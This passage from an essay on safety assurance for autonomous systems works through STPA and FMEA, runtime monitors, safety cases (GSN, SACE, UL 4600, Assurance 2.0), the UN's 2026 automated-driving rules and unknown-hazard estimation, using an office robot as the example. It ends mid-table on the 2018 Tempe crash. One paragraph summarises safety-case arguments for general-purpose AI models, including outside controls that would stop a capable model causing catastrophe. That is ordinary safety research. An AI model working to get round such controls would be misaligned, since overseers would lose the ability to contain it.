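Finally, the team looks for causal scenarios, the reasons an unsafe order might occur. Thomas (2024) traces the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in this way. The spacecraft crashed because its computer switched off the descent engines in the air, 40 m above the surface according to the handbook. The computer did so because its process model wrongly showed the lander on the ground, after vibration from the unfolding legs caused the sensors to signal a touchdown. Engineers knew that the legs would produce such signals, but the software requirements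 didn't mention them.

For the fire door, the team might find that the escape route moved during building work and that the manager had no way to update the robot's map. In other scenarios, a correct order has no effect, such as an order to brake on a freshly mopped floor. The team turns each scenario into further constraints. The fire door scenario leads to two: the robot must not wait on a marked escape route, and the manager must update the map before a route changes.

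### How the methods compare

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. They advocate the method, so comparisons by other researchers are useful.

Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a likely crash and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They compared the results with an STPA analysis from an earlier study. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA identified 21. In their table, 11 STPA hazards match 13 FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each match two from FMEA. The other 11 STPA hazards and eight FMEA hazards have no match. A summary diagram shows nine hazards found only by STPA, apparently because it subtracts the 13 matching FMEA hazards from the 22.

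FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for communication errors such as delayed signals, but Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the overall results were similar. Neither method identified a hazard from human error, possibly because the system involves little human input, so the study could not test Leveson's argument about people and organisations.

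Other comparisons favour STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates it above functional hazard analysis, another established method. Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis methods for control systems in nuclear power plants, reports that in some systems STPA has revealed faults that older methods had missed. But the two analyses in the collision-avoidance study together identified 30 distinct hazards, which gives a team good reason to use more than one method if it has the resources.

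### From a hazardous scenario to a speed rule

Hawkins and colleagues describe each hazardous scenario for an autonomous system in three parts: what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings, and the decision it makes. To find these scenarios, a team lists the options at a decision point and considers each one against what is really there and what the software has registered.

If an object is in the robot's path, carrying on is hazardous whether or not the software has detected it. Stopping may also be hazardous, because the robot could become an obstruction. False detections can be hazardous too. For example, a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may cause a rear-end collision. The final description of the scenario leaves out what the software detected, because that is a possible cause and not part of the scenario.

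One scenario for the office robot is:

- Operating scenario: the robot is following its planned path along a corridor.
- Environment state: a person steps out of a doorway 0.5 m ahead.
- Decision: the robot passes the doorway at its top speed of 1.5 m/s.

At that speed the robot needs 1.5 m to stop. It covers the 0.5 m in a third of a second, before the brakes engage, and hits the person at full speed. Even instant detection would not prevent the collision, because braking alone takes 0.75 m. At 0.6 m/s the robot rolls 0.3 m before braking and another 0.12 m while braking, so it stops after 0.42 m. The team therefore adds a safety requirement: *within 2 m of a doorway, the robot shall travel no faster than 0.6 m/s.*

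With a full load, the robot needs 0.48 m, which leaves a margin of only 2 cm. It also fails the earlier requirement to keep a 0.3 m gap. Meeting that requirement would limit its speed near doorways to about 0.3 m/s. The team could choose the lower speed, accept a smaller gap at doorways, or keep the robot on the side of the corridor that has no doors.

The rule also slows the robot. If there is a door every 4 m, the whole corridor is within 2 m of a doorway, so a 40 m trip takes 67 seconds instead of 27. Some risk remains, because the robot will still bump into a person who steps out 0.2 m ahead, though with only 16% of the energy it has at top speed.

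Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat its failure analysis after changing the design, in case the change creates new hazards. For example, a robot that slows abruptly at every door could trip someone walking behind it.

### Handing over to a person

A speed rule reduces the risk in one known scenario. Developers also need a plan for situations the system cannot handle, and one option is for a person to take over.

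Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 30 m/s, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Handover may therefore work when the car can anticipate the need for it, as at the end of a motorway, but not when a lorry ahead has just shed its load.

People are also poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, as the fatal Uber test crash of 2018 illustrates. Their skills fade without practice, yet they have to take over in the hardest situations. They may misunderstand a safe manoeuvre and override it, or be unsure whether they or the machine is in control.

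Repeated handovers add to the danger. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough. It may keep control for too long as the channel narrows, or hand over in a wide stretch when the crew aren't ready. The office robot has an easier task, because it stops before it calls a member of staff and can usually wait for help.

### Backups, reduced operation and safe stops

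Redundancy provides a second way to do a job if the first one fails. Identical copies share flaws, so Hawkins and colleagues want diversity, for example through different development teams or specifications for each component. They warn that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software.

Engineers can combine the alternatives in two main ways. In a recovery block, a program tests the output of one component and switches to the next if the output fails. This works only if somebody can write a test that recognises a wrong answer. In N-version programming, several components work on the same problem and another program compares their answers, often choosing the majority answer. This requires no separate test, but if two of three person detectors learned from pictures without wheelchair users, both may miss a wheelchair user and outvote the detector that is right.

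Backups can also share a power supply. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft batteries whose manufacturer expected the cells to vent gas once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke after a battery malfunction, but the malfunction also shut down that system's power supply.

Another option is a degraded mode, in which the system works in a reduced operating domain or with fewer abilities. At emergency roadworks, a car could drive more slowly, or it could keep only its lane-keeping function and leave the rest to the driver, which brings back the problems of handover.

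Sensors may not directly measure the condition that should trigger a degraded mode, so designers use a substitute. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that treats rapid wiping as the sign that rain has reached the car's rainfall limit. This is conservative because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the true limit, but a blocked rain sensor would remove that protection. Other boundaries are vague. For example, a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow might encounter sleet.

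Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it is not always safe. A drone that the wind has blown out to sea should not land on the water, and an insulin pump that stops may harm the patient. The office robot would do better to move slowly to the nearest marked waiting bay, and to stop where it is only if it can't get there. Moving after a problem can also be dangerous, as the 2023 Cruise crash showed, so the robot must first check that nobody is in contact with it.

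### Runtime monitors with a simpler controller

A runtime monitor checks a system's behaviour against set limits while the system operates. In one common design, a complex planner controls the system until the monitor detects that the system is about to break a limit. The monitor then passes control to a much simpler controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. This lets a team use a learned planner without proving that every decision it makes is safe, but the team must instead verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

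The monitor must act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose the office robot's simple controller can only brake, and its monitor reads the laser scanner ten times a second. At top speed with a full load, the robot needs 1.875 m to stop. It may travel 0.15 m between readings and must leave a gap of 0.3 m, so the monitor has to act when a stationary obstacle is about 2.3 m away. At 0.6 m/s this trigger distance falls to 0.84 m, so a slow robot can get much closer to people without triggering the monitor.

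According to Hawkins and colleagues, one of the hardest parts of designing a monitor is choosing the right limits. They want the monitor to be independent of the components it checks, although it may use the same inputs. But if the planner and the monitor both rely on a scanner that misses a glass door, neither will react to the door.

False alarms are also a problem. The self-driving golf cart that Bloomfield and colleagues tested sometimes braked for an object at a fixed, safe distance because it measured the object as too close. They proposed having the cart react only after several braking signals in a row. For the office robot, waiting for three readings instead of one would add 0.2 seconds, or 0.3 m at top speed, so the monitor would have to start counting from further away. Without a filter like this, the robot might stop so often that its owners switch the monitor off.

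Monitors can also track slow changes. If the robot's stopping distance grows by a centimetre a week, staff can replace the brake pads before the distance exceeds its limit.

### Security attacks

An attacker can cause a hazard even when nothing has failed. Leveson and Thomas apply the same steps to security as to safety. The robot blocking an escape route is equally dangerous whether its map is old or an intruder has altered it, so the attack becomes another causal scenario. FMEA can similarly include "threat modes". Sulaman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who pretends to be a measuring device.

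Deliberate attacks undermine safety calculations that assume failures happen by chance. Two independent sensors may almost never fail by accident in the same hour, but an attacker can blind both at once and choose the worst moment to do it. Attackers can also exploit safety features. An intruder who can send the office robots' remote stop command can leave a whole fleet standing in the corridors.

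Security measures can themselves cause losses. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-hire company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Every car on a ferry moves this way, so the hire cars could not drive off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Safety and security engineers therefore need to review each other's changes.

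### Managing assurance deficits

Sometimes a team knows what it doesn't know. Such a gap is an assurance deficit if it weakens confidence in a safety claim. Suppose the tenants install frosted glass partitions in one wing of the office, and nobody knows how reliably the robot's scanner detects them. The team has four options:

- Redesign the robot. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding a different type of sensor for translucent walls. The team then has to show that the new sensor detects frosted glass.
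- Restrict its operation. The robot can stay out of that wing, provided that its map is correct and it knows where it is.
- Gather knowledge. If the robot detects the glass in 300 representative and independent test approaches out of 300, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%.
- Accept the risk. This may be reasonable if the robot moves slowly there and the partitions are strong, but not if people sit just behind thin glass.

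The team can combine these options, for example by keeping the robot out of the wing until the tests are complete.

Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not exposed to it. Engineers make the decision for a driverless car, while its passengers and other road users bear the risk. The guidance therefore asks developers to document and communicate the basis for accepting a risk. If nobody records the deficit, the organisation accepts the risk without deciding to.

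### What the analysts don't think of

All these methods depend on the analysts' imagination. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a team analysing operation outside the intended domain can consider only the conditions it can imagine. For example, a team may go through every guideword without mentioning glass doors if it has never considered them.

Supporters reply that structured methods make people less dependent on inspiration. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal way to construct causal scenarios, to help new analysts who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. A reviewer can also check whether the team considered all four kinds of unsafe control action for every order. This check covers only what is in the diagram, so if the team left out the cleaner who moves the robot by hand, the check won't cover what happens when she does.

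A second reply is that controlling a hazard can protect against causes nobody imagined. The office robot's monitor brakes for an obstacle whether the planner's error comes from a software bug, poor training data or an intruder. This reply is more convincing than the first, but it applies only to hazards the team has identified and the monitor can detect.

The comparison by Sulaman and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many hazards two methods can miss together. FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards in the STPA analysis. If it also found half of all the hazards, its 19 distinct entries in the combined list imply a total of 38. The two methods together found 30, so they would have missed about eight. This calculation assumes that the analyses were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Some hazards are probably hard to find with any method, so the true number missed could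 well be higher.

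## Confidence from an explicit safety argument

A hazard analysis lists hazards and the measures against them, a proof establishes a theorem, and a test programme records hours of testing. None of these shows that the whole system is safe, so somebody has to infer that from the documents. Engineers who put most trust in explicit arguments think this inference easily goes wrong, because people usually make it without writing it down.

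For example, the office robot's file could contain a test report showing that the detector finds people in 95% of frames at 1.8 to 2.1 m. That is enough when an unloaded robot approaches someone who is standing still, but when a loaded robot and a walking person approach each other, the detector needs to work from about 5.8 m. The report and the requirement are both accurate, and a manager who ticked off the contents of the file would find nothing missing. The mismatch becomes apparent only when someone writes "the robot detects people early enough, as the test report shows" and a colleague looks up the distance.

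Every other source of confidence depends on a similar step. A proof about braking supports safety only if the real brakes behave like the model. Test hours without incidents count as evidence only if the tests resemble normal use, and a list of controlled hazards is reassuring only if it covers enough of the hazards. An engineer who relies on any of these is already making an argument, even if it is unwritten. Once it is written down, other people can challenge a particular step instead of voicing general unease, and the team can see what to recheck after a change. For example, when the tenants hang a mirror in the corridor, the engineers can look up which claims depended on there being no mirror.

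A safety case consists of a written argument and the evidence for it. Under a common definition that Hawkins and colleagues use, each case covers a given application in a given environment.

### From Piper Alpha to a notation

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His 1990 report recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, covering both the equipment and how the operator managed safety. Regulations of 1992 made this a legal duty.

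The idea predated Cullen, since British nuclear sites and onshore chemical plants already had to produce similar documents. Offshore, inspectors had previously checked platforms against detailed rules, and an operator that followed the rules could regard anything else as the inspectors' responsibility. Cullen's approach required the operator to explain why its own platform was safe enough.

Safety cases spread to railways and defence, and many of them were hundreds of pages of prose in which readers had to hunt for the reasoning. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows an argument as a diagram. Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety* (1998), extended it with reusable patterns. The main elements are:

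| Element | Drawn as | What it contains | Example for the office robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is either true or false | The risk of hitting someone who steps out of a doorway is low enough |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The way in which smaller claims support a larger one | Take each doorway on the floor in turn |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Information that fixes what a claim covers | The floor plan |
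| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the argument takes as true | The robot's map shows every doorway |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | Some doorways hide more of the room than others |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Speed logs and braking tests |

Arrows with solid heads lead from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A reader can start at the top claim and follow the solid-headed arrows down to the evidence. A small diamond marks a claim that has no support yet.

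Assumptions need as much scrutiny as evidence does. Suppose builders cut a new doorway and nobody updates the map. The robot then passes the doorway at full speed, but the software that checks the speed logs uses the same map, so it finds no violation.

### The eight stages of SACE

York's SACE guidance applies GSN to autonomous systems. It provides argument patterns, which are diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system, and 31 activities that produce the material to fill them. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mostly revises the last stage. Each stage contributes mainly to one of the three aspects of assurance:

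| Stage | What the team has to show about the office robot | Main aspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The description of the floor and its scenarios includes everything that could affect safety | Required behaviour |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The team has found the decisions that could lead to harm, such as passing a doorway at full speed | Required behaviour |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The requirements on the whole robot deal with each of those scenarios | Required behaviour |
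| 4. Safety requirements | The requirements on the scanner, detector and brakes preserve the intent of the overall ones | Required behaviour, carried into implementation |
| 5. Design | The design can meet the requirements, and a reviewer has checked it for dangerous errors | Implementation and evidence |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The team has found and dealt with the dangerous failures that the design makes possible | Deviations |
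| 7. Operation out of context | The robot recognises the edge of its domain, crosses it safely and remains safe beyond it | Deviations |
| 8. Verification | Tests and other evidence show that the robot meets its requirements | Implementation and evidence |

Although the stages are numbered, Hawkins and colleagues expect the team to go back to some of them after discoveries in others. For example, a scanner from an outside supplier may not meet the requirement the team derived for it. The team then adds a second sensor, which changes the design, the requirements on both sensors and the list of possible failures.

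In Stage 4, Hawkins and colleagues want the team to explain why the detailed requirements are sufficient to meet the overall ones. A table that links each detailed requirement to an overall one isn't enough. The robot must react within 0.5 s and the detector must answer within 0.2 s, but linking these two requirements doesn't show that the allowances for the sensors, detector, planning and brakes add up to 0.5 s.

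### How the SACE argument fits together

The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, one about operation inside the operating domain and one about operation outside it.

Inside the domain, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The system is sufficiently safe if the team has sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario.
2. The safe operating concept, a set of requirements on the whole system, specifies behaviour that mitigates those scenarios. The team therefore has to show that the system satisfies it.
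3. Each requirement has either direct evidence that the system meets it, or more detailed requirements at the next level of design, or both.
4. At each level, the team has also dealt with hazardous failures that the design could introduce.

The last step is necessary because a system can meet all its requirements and still do something else dangerous. The robot might stop for people as required but tip a box into their path because of a fault in its arm-mounted parcel tray.

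The argument has to cover operation outside the domain, whether planned, such as a member of staff steering the robot by hand, or unplanned, such as a power cut that darkens the corridor. SACE makes it difficult for developers to treat anything outside the domain as somebody else's misuse, because the top claim covers the system's whole life, and stage 7 has six activities, more than any other stage.

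### Where the confidence arguments attach

A safety argument can be logically sound and still start from an incomplete list of hazardous scenarios. If a team identified 30 scenarios and mitigated all 30, its claim to have mitigated every identified scenario is true, even if it missed eight others. SACE therefore separates the argument that the system is safe from arguments for confidence in the material used in that safety argument.

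A black square on the diagram, called an assurance claim point, marks where one of these confidence arguments attaches. The top-level diagram has such points for the operating context, the list of hazardous scenarios and the safe operating concept, among others. Most of what SACE adds to an ordinary safety case is at these points. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to the importance of managing uncertainty in autonomous systems.

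The argument for confidence in the list of scenarios has two parts. First, the team argues that it used a good method, meaning that it analysed all the relevant decisions and considered how the system interacts with its surroundings. Second, the team validates the list, for example by having an independent expert review it or by running simulations to look for omissions.

A weakness of this pattern is that the same report on the system's decisions is the evidence for both claims about the method. If the analysts forgot that cleaners sometimes move the robot by hand, the report is wrong about both the decisions and the interactions. The two supports in the diagram would then fail together, so most of the protection has to come from the independent validation.

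The top claim also covers the system's whole operational life, but SACE's guidance covers only work before deployment, and only for a single system. The operator has to add maintenance and monitoring. An owner of several robots would also need an argument about what happens when they meet, for example in a narrow corridor.

### The office robot's complete argument

Suppose the robot's team has done all the work described so far and gathered good results. In outline, its case might be:

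- The robot is sufficiently safe to carry post and parcels on this floor, which here means at most one harmful contact in 10,000 hours.
  - It is sufficiently safe inside its operating domain: adults moving at up to 1.5 m/s, opaque doors, a dry floor, at least 100 lux, loads up to 20 kg and working hours only.
    - It detects people in its path early enough to stop. Evidence: in test approaches with a full load, it detected the person from at least 5.8 m in 999 of 1,000 cases.
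    - It can stop for a person who steps out of a doorway 0.5 m ahead. Evidence: a speed limit of 0.3 m/s within 2 m of doorways, speed logs and braking tests.
    - It does not wait on escape routes. Evidence: tests in which it gets stuck near a fire door, and the manager's procedure for updating the map.
    - Harmful contacts from any cause are rare enough. Evidence: 30,000 test hours without one.
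  - It remains sufficiently safe outside that domain.
    - It recognises that it has left the domain. Evidence: tests in dim light and near unmarked glass.
    - It then moves slowly to a waiting bay or, if it can't, stops and calls a member of staff. Evidence: tests of both responses.

Confidence arguments give reasons to trust the description of the domain, the list of hazardous scenarios and the test hours. For the test hours, the team has to show that the corridors were as busy as usual and that the robot ran the same software it will run in service.

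The team has lowered the doorway speed limit from 0.6 m/s to 0.3 m/s so that a fully loaded robot keeps the required gap. The robot now takes 133 seconds instead of 67 to travel a 40 m corridor with a door every 4 m. If it completed its test hours under the old limit, the team has to argue that those hours still count. A slower robot hits people with less force, but it may get in their way more often.

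The test hours and the doorway rule support each other. If someone steps out half a metre ahead only once in 5,000 hours, the test record contains about six such events. Even six successes out of six would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence, so the team needs the speed rule and the braking tests for this case. But the test hours can reveal harm from causes that nobody listed.

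The weakest claim in the argument is that the robot recognises when it has left its domain, and in particular that it recognises children. Excluding children from the domain made the rest of the case easier to make, but it also removed the team's reason to include them in the training pictures and the test hours. The detector may therefore never have been trained or tested on children.

More test hours of the same kind would hardly help. Suppose staff bring children in for two of the robot's 50 working hours each week. Even if the 30,000-hour test had included visits at that rate, the robot would have spent only 1,200 hours with a child present. If no harmful contact occurred in those hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate with a child present would be one per 400 hours, which is 25 times the limit.

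The team could program the robot to stop for anyone shorter than 1.4 m, but then it would also stop for many wheelchair users, whom the domain includes. It could rely on the building manager to keep the robots docked when children visit, but the argument would then depend on an assumption about people's schedules instead of a claim about the detector. A better remedy would be to train and test the detector on children even though they are outside the domain. Until then, the diagram should have a diamond under the claim about the detector to show that it still lacks support.

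### What UL 4600, Assurance 2.0 and the BIG argument add

SACE is one of several frameworks for writing such a case. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to products that operate without human supervision. It lists many topics that a safety case must address, from sensor faults to passenger behaviour, and developers have to explain any omission. The lists help developers find gaps, though an organisation could treat them as boxes to tick. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe a particular road test.

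By contrast, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems (SASWG), deliberately avoids tying its objectives to any argument structure. Some objectives use words such as "appropriate", and developers have to justify how they interpret those words.

UL 4600's most useful addition is its requirement for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case remains true after deployment. For the office robot, one indicator could be the distance at which it first detects each person. If that distance starts to fall below 5.8 m, a claim in the case is false, and the team can act before the accident rate changes.

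An indicator is useful only if it is related to harm. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) summarises tests of several indicators, which the European Commission presented in October 2026, on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance would correctly indicate which was the crash about 88% of the time. That is good for such a simple measurement, but most alarms based on it would be false because normal driving is far more common than crashing. It is therefore better suited to tracking trends than to judging single trips.

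Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, concentrates on the quality of the reasoning. It allows only a few kinds of argument step, and each step needs a reason why the smaller claims establish the larger one. For the robot, the argument "there were 30,000 clean hours, so the contact rate is acceptable" would also need a claim that the hours resemble normal use.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want teams to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. If a good detector passes a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 90% of the time, a pass raises the odds that the detector is good by a factor of only 1.1. A file full of such easy tests may provide little reason for confidence. A pass on a harder test, which good detectors pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 10% of the time, raises the odds by a factor of nine.

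In Assurance 2.0, a "defeater" is a recorded reason to doubt part of the argument. For example, a defeater for the detection claim might be that none of the people in the tests was carrying a large box. The team searches for defeaters, then answers each one or openly accepts the doubt that remains. Bloomfield and Rushby want the team to continue until no new information is likely to overturn the conclusion. This is demanding for a robot in an open environment, and people still have to judge when they have searched enough.

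York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, by Habli and colleagues (2025), instead covers more than safety. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as fairness and privacy. An integrated case connects those concerns to the technical work, including the SACE and AMLAS arguments for the system and its learned components. A grounded case follows established safety practice, for example by matching the effort to the risk.

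The difference would matter to the wheelchair users in the robot's building, because the robot could meet an overall limit on harmful contacts while posing a much higher risk to them than to others. A SACE argument would cover this only if its definition of "sufficiently safe" included how risk is shared, whereas a BIG argument has to address it directly.

The frameworks are compatible. The robot's team could use SACE for the structure, UL 4600 to look for missing topics and choose indicators, Assurance 2.0 to test the reasoning, and the BIG argument to ask who benefits and who bears the risk. For a slow robot on one floor, doing all of that would probably not be worth the effort. If the team could add only one thing to SACE, I would choose a small set of indicators, because the building will change and the written case will go out of date.

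### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Even the first stage of SACE is difficult for these models, because people can use one model for tutoring, programming or almost anything else, and the situations it will meet have no fixed limits. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. An argument from inability is the easiest to test, but developers have to make it again for each more capable model, and at some point it will probably stop being true.

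### The UN rules of June 2026

Safety cases are now part of international vehicle regulation. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems that perform the whole driving task. It adopted two versions because two groups of countries belong to different agreements. The versions have identical content, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

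UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, which allows a vehicle approved in one country to be sold in the others without further checks. The parallel global technical regulation, No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries that voted for No. 26.

The rules place four main duties on manufacturers:

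- They must submit a safety case. A summary of the draft by Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes it as claims, arguments and evidence that the system meets the requirements and is free from unreasonable risk. The law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* adds that the system has to cope with normal, critical and failure situations within its operating domain.
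- They must run a safety management system, the organisation's own process for finding and controlling risks, throughout the life of the driving system. Auditors check it.
- They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal. They also have to show that their test environments, including the simulators, are credible.
- They must monitor the vehicles in service and report critical and significant occurrences. The vehicles have to record safety-relevant data.

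UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

The rules contain fewer fixed tests than older vehicle regulations. When the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group presented them in March 2026, he explained that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the same point, contrasting the safety case with a single performance threshold.

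This approach is sensible for vehicles whose designs and operating domains differ so much. A braking test on a dry track would reveal little about how a robotaxi handles a procession. But the approach makes approval depend on how well officials can judge an argument. Two authorities could read the same case and disagree, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient authority's approval would also be valid in the other's country.

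The UN working party on automated vehicles has tried to reduce such differences with guidance on the structure of a safety case and the evidence that manufacturers should provide. A draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also covers confirmatory testing, so authorities need not rely on the manufacturer's paperwork alone.

UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, while the working party's secretary told AFP that he expected January 2027. The official notification confirms the later date for Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027.

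The global technical regulation has no equivalent date. The committee for the 1998 agreement established it in June, as reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), but that does not bind any manufacturer. Each country is then expected to start its own process for putting some or all of the text into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. A country that cannot do so notifies the forum and gives the reason. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed safety cases as a topic.

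The new UN rules apply to road vehicles such as cars, buses and lorries, so they don't require the office robot's makers to write a safety case. The expert groups that reviewed existing vehicle regulations concluded that delivery robots might need their own category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

End-to-end driving systems are also on the agenda for the next phase. Japan has proposed that the drafting group first identify the problems they raise and then consider special requirements. Its paper mentions the difficulty of reproducing a fault or finding the cause of an accident. A safety case for such a car could not follow the middle of the SACE argument, where requirements pass down to separate parts, so it would have to rely much more on tests of the whole car and on the car's performance in service.

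## Whether behaviour and hazards can be listed completely

Specifications and hazard analyses both depend on lists of situations, so any gaps in those lists are also gaps in the safety case. Engineers disagree about whether such a list can ever be complete enough to justify most of the confidence in a system's safety on public roads. Those who doubt it would put more effort into long testing and into designs that can handle unexpected situations.

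### What people intend and what they specify

Burton and colleagues define the semantic gap as the difference between people's intentions for a system, which are implicit and often ambiguous, and the explicit specification that engineers build from. They attribute this gap to the system's open environment, the system's complexity, and the loss of human judgement, which previously did not need to be written down.

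One example is AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends fluids and blood pressure drugs for intensive care patients with sepsis. It is intended to cure the patient. The system uses 48 recorded variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, and favours the treatments most likely to lead to a better state. It ignores the patient's history and anything missing from the electronic record, so it might work exactly as specified and still recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

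Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning doesn't avoid the problem of listing required behaviour completely, because developers must then show that the learned behaviour matches an intention they never wrote down. They describe a classifier that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

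### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain how the standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the office robot, the four areas might contain:

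| Area | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A person walks towards the robot in a well-lit corridor |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | The robot approaches an unmarked glass door |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | After an office party, a foil balloon drifts in front of the scanner and hides a person |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A cleaner's new trolley plays music |

The team starts with what it knows, looking for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. It changes the design or restricts the system's use until the risk is acceptable. It then plans its tests, checks the known scenarios, and searches for unknown ones with methods such as simulation and randomised trials. Once somebody has seen the balloon, it moves from area 3 to area 2. If the team then makes the robot slow down whenever something blocks its scanner at close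 range, and tests show that this works, the balloon moves to area 1.

The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level, not that area 3 is empty. This is more reasonable than demanding a complete list, but the team still has to estimate the risk from hazardous scenarios it hasn't identified.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

I. J. Good published a method for estimating this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose the office robots' team logs every event that its scenarios don't cover. After 20,000 hours it has logged 1,000 of these surprises, and 120 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 120 / 1,000, or 12%.

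This is because 120 of the 1,000 surprises in the log were each the only one of their kind. If one surprise were removed at random, there would be a 12% chance that the other 999 would not have prepared the team for it. The next surprise should have about the same chance of being new.

The robots meet a surprise every 20 hours and a new kind of surprise about every 167 hours. Most new kinds are probably harmless. But if one in 50 caused a harmful contact, new kinds alone would cause one about every 8,300 hours, which is more often than the robots' limit of one every 10,000 hours.

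The estimate assumes that future surprises come from the same mix as past ones, so a new building or new software makes it less reliable. It also treats each surprise as independent. If one party releases ten balloons, the log contains ten surprises of a single kind, which makes new kinds seem less likely than they should. The estimate also depends on how the analysts group surprises. If they count a person carrying a tall plant and a person carrying a large box as the same kind, they will have fewer kinds that occur only once. The log also omits any event that nobody notices.

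How quickly the unknown part shrinks depends on how the risk is spread. Koopman has long argued that driverless cars face a heavy tail, in which a great many kinds of surprise are each very rare but together are common. Compare two buildings in which unknown hazards arise once in 1,000 hours overall:

| | Ten kinds of hazard | 10,000 kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind arises | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 10 million hours |
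| Kinds the team meets in 30,000 hours | 9 or 10 | About 30 |
| Risk left after fixing all of those | 5% | 99.7% |

In the second building, halving the risk by fixing hazards as they appear would take about 7 million hours. After 30 successful repairs, the risk would have barely fallen. The team could still tell from the log which building it was in, because by then nearly all the surprises would be repeats with ten kinds, and nearly all would be new with 10,000.

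### A pedestrian outside a crossing: Tempe, 2018

In three well-documented failures, the question is whether a longer list would have prevented the harm. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

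| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it expected or did |
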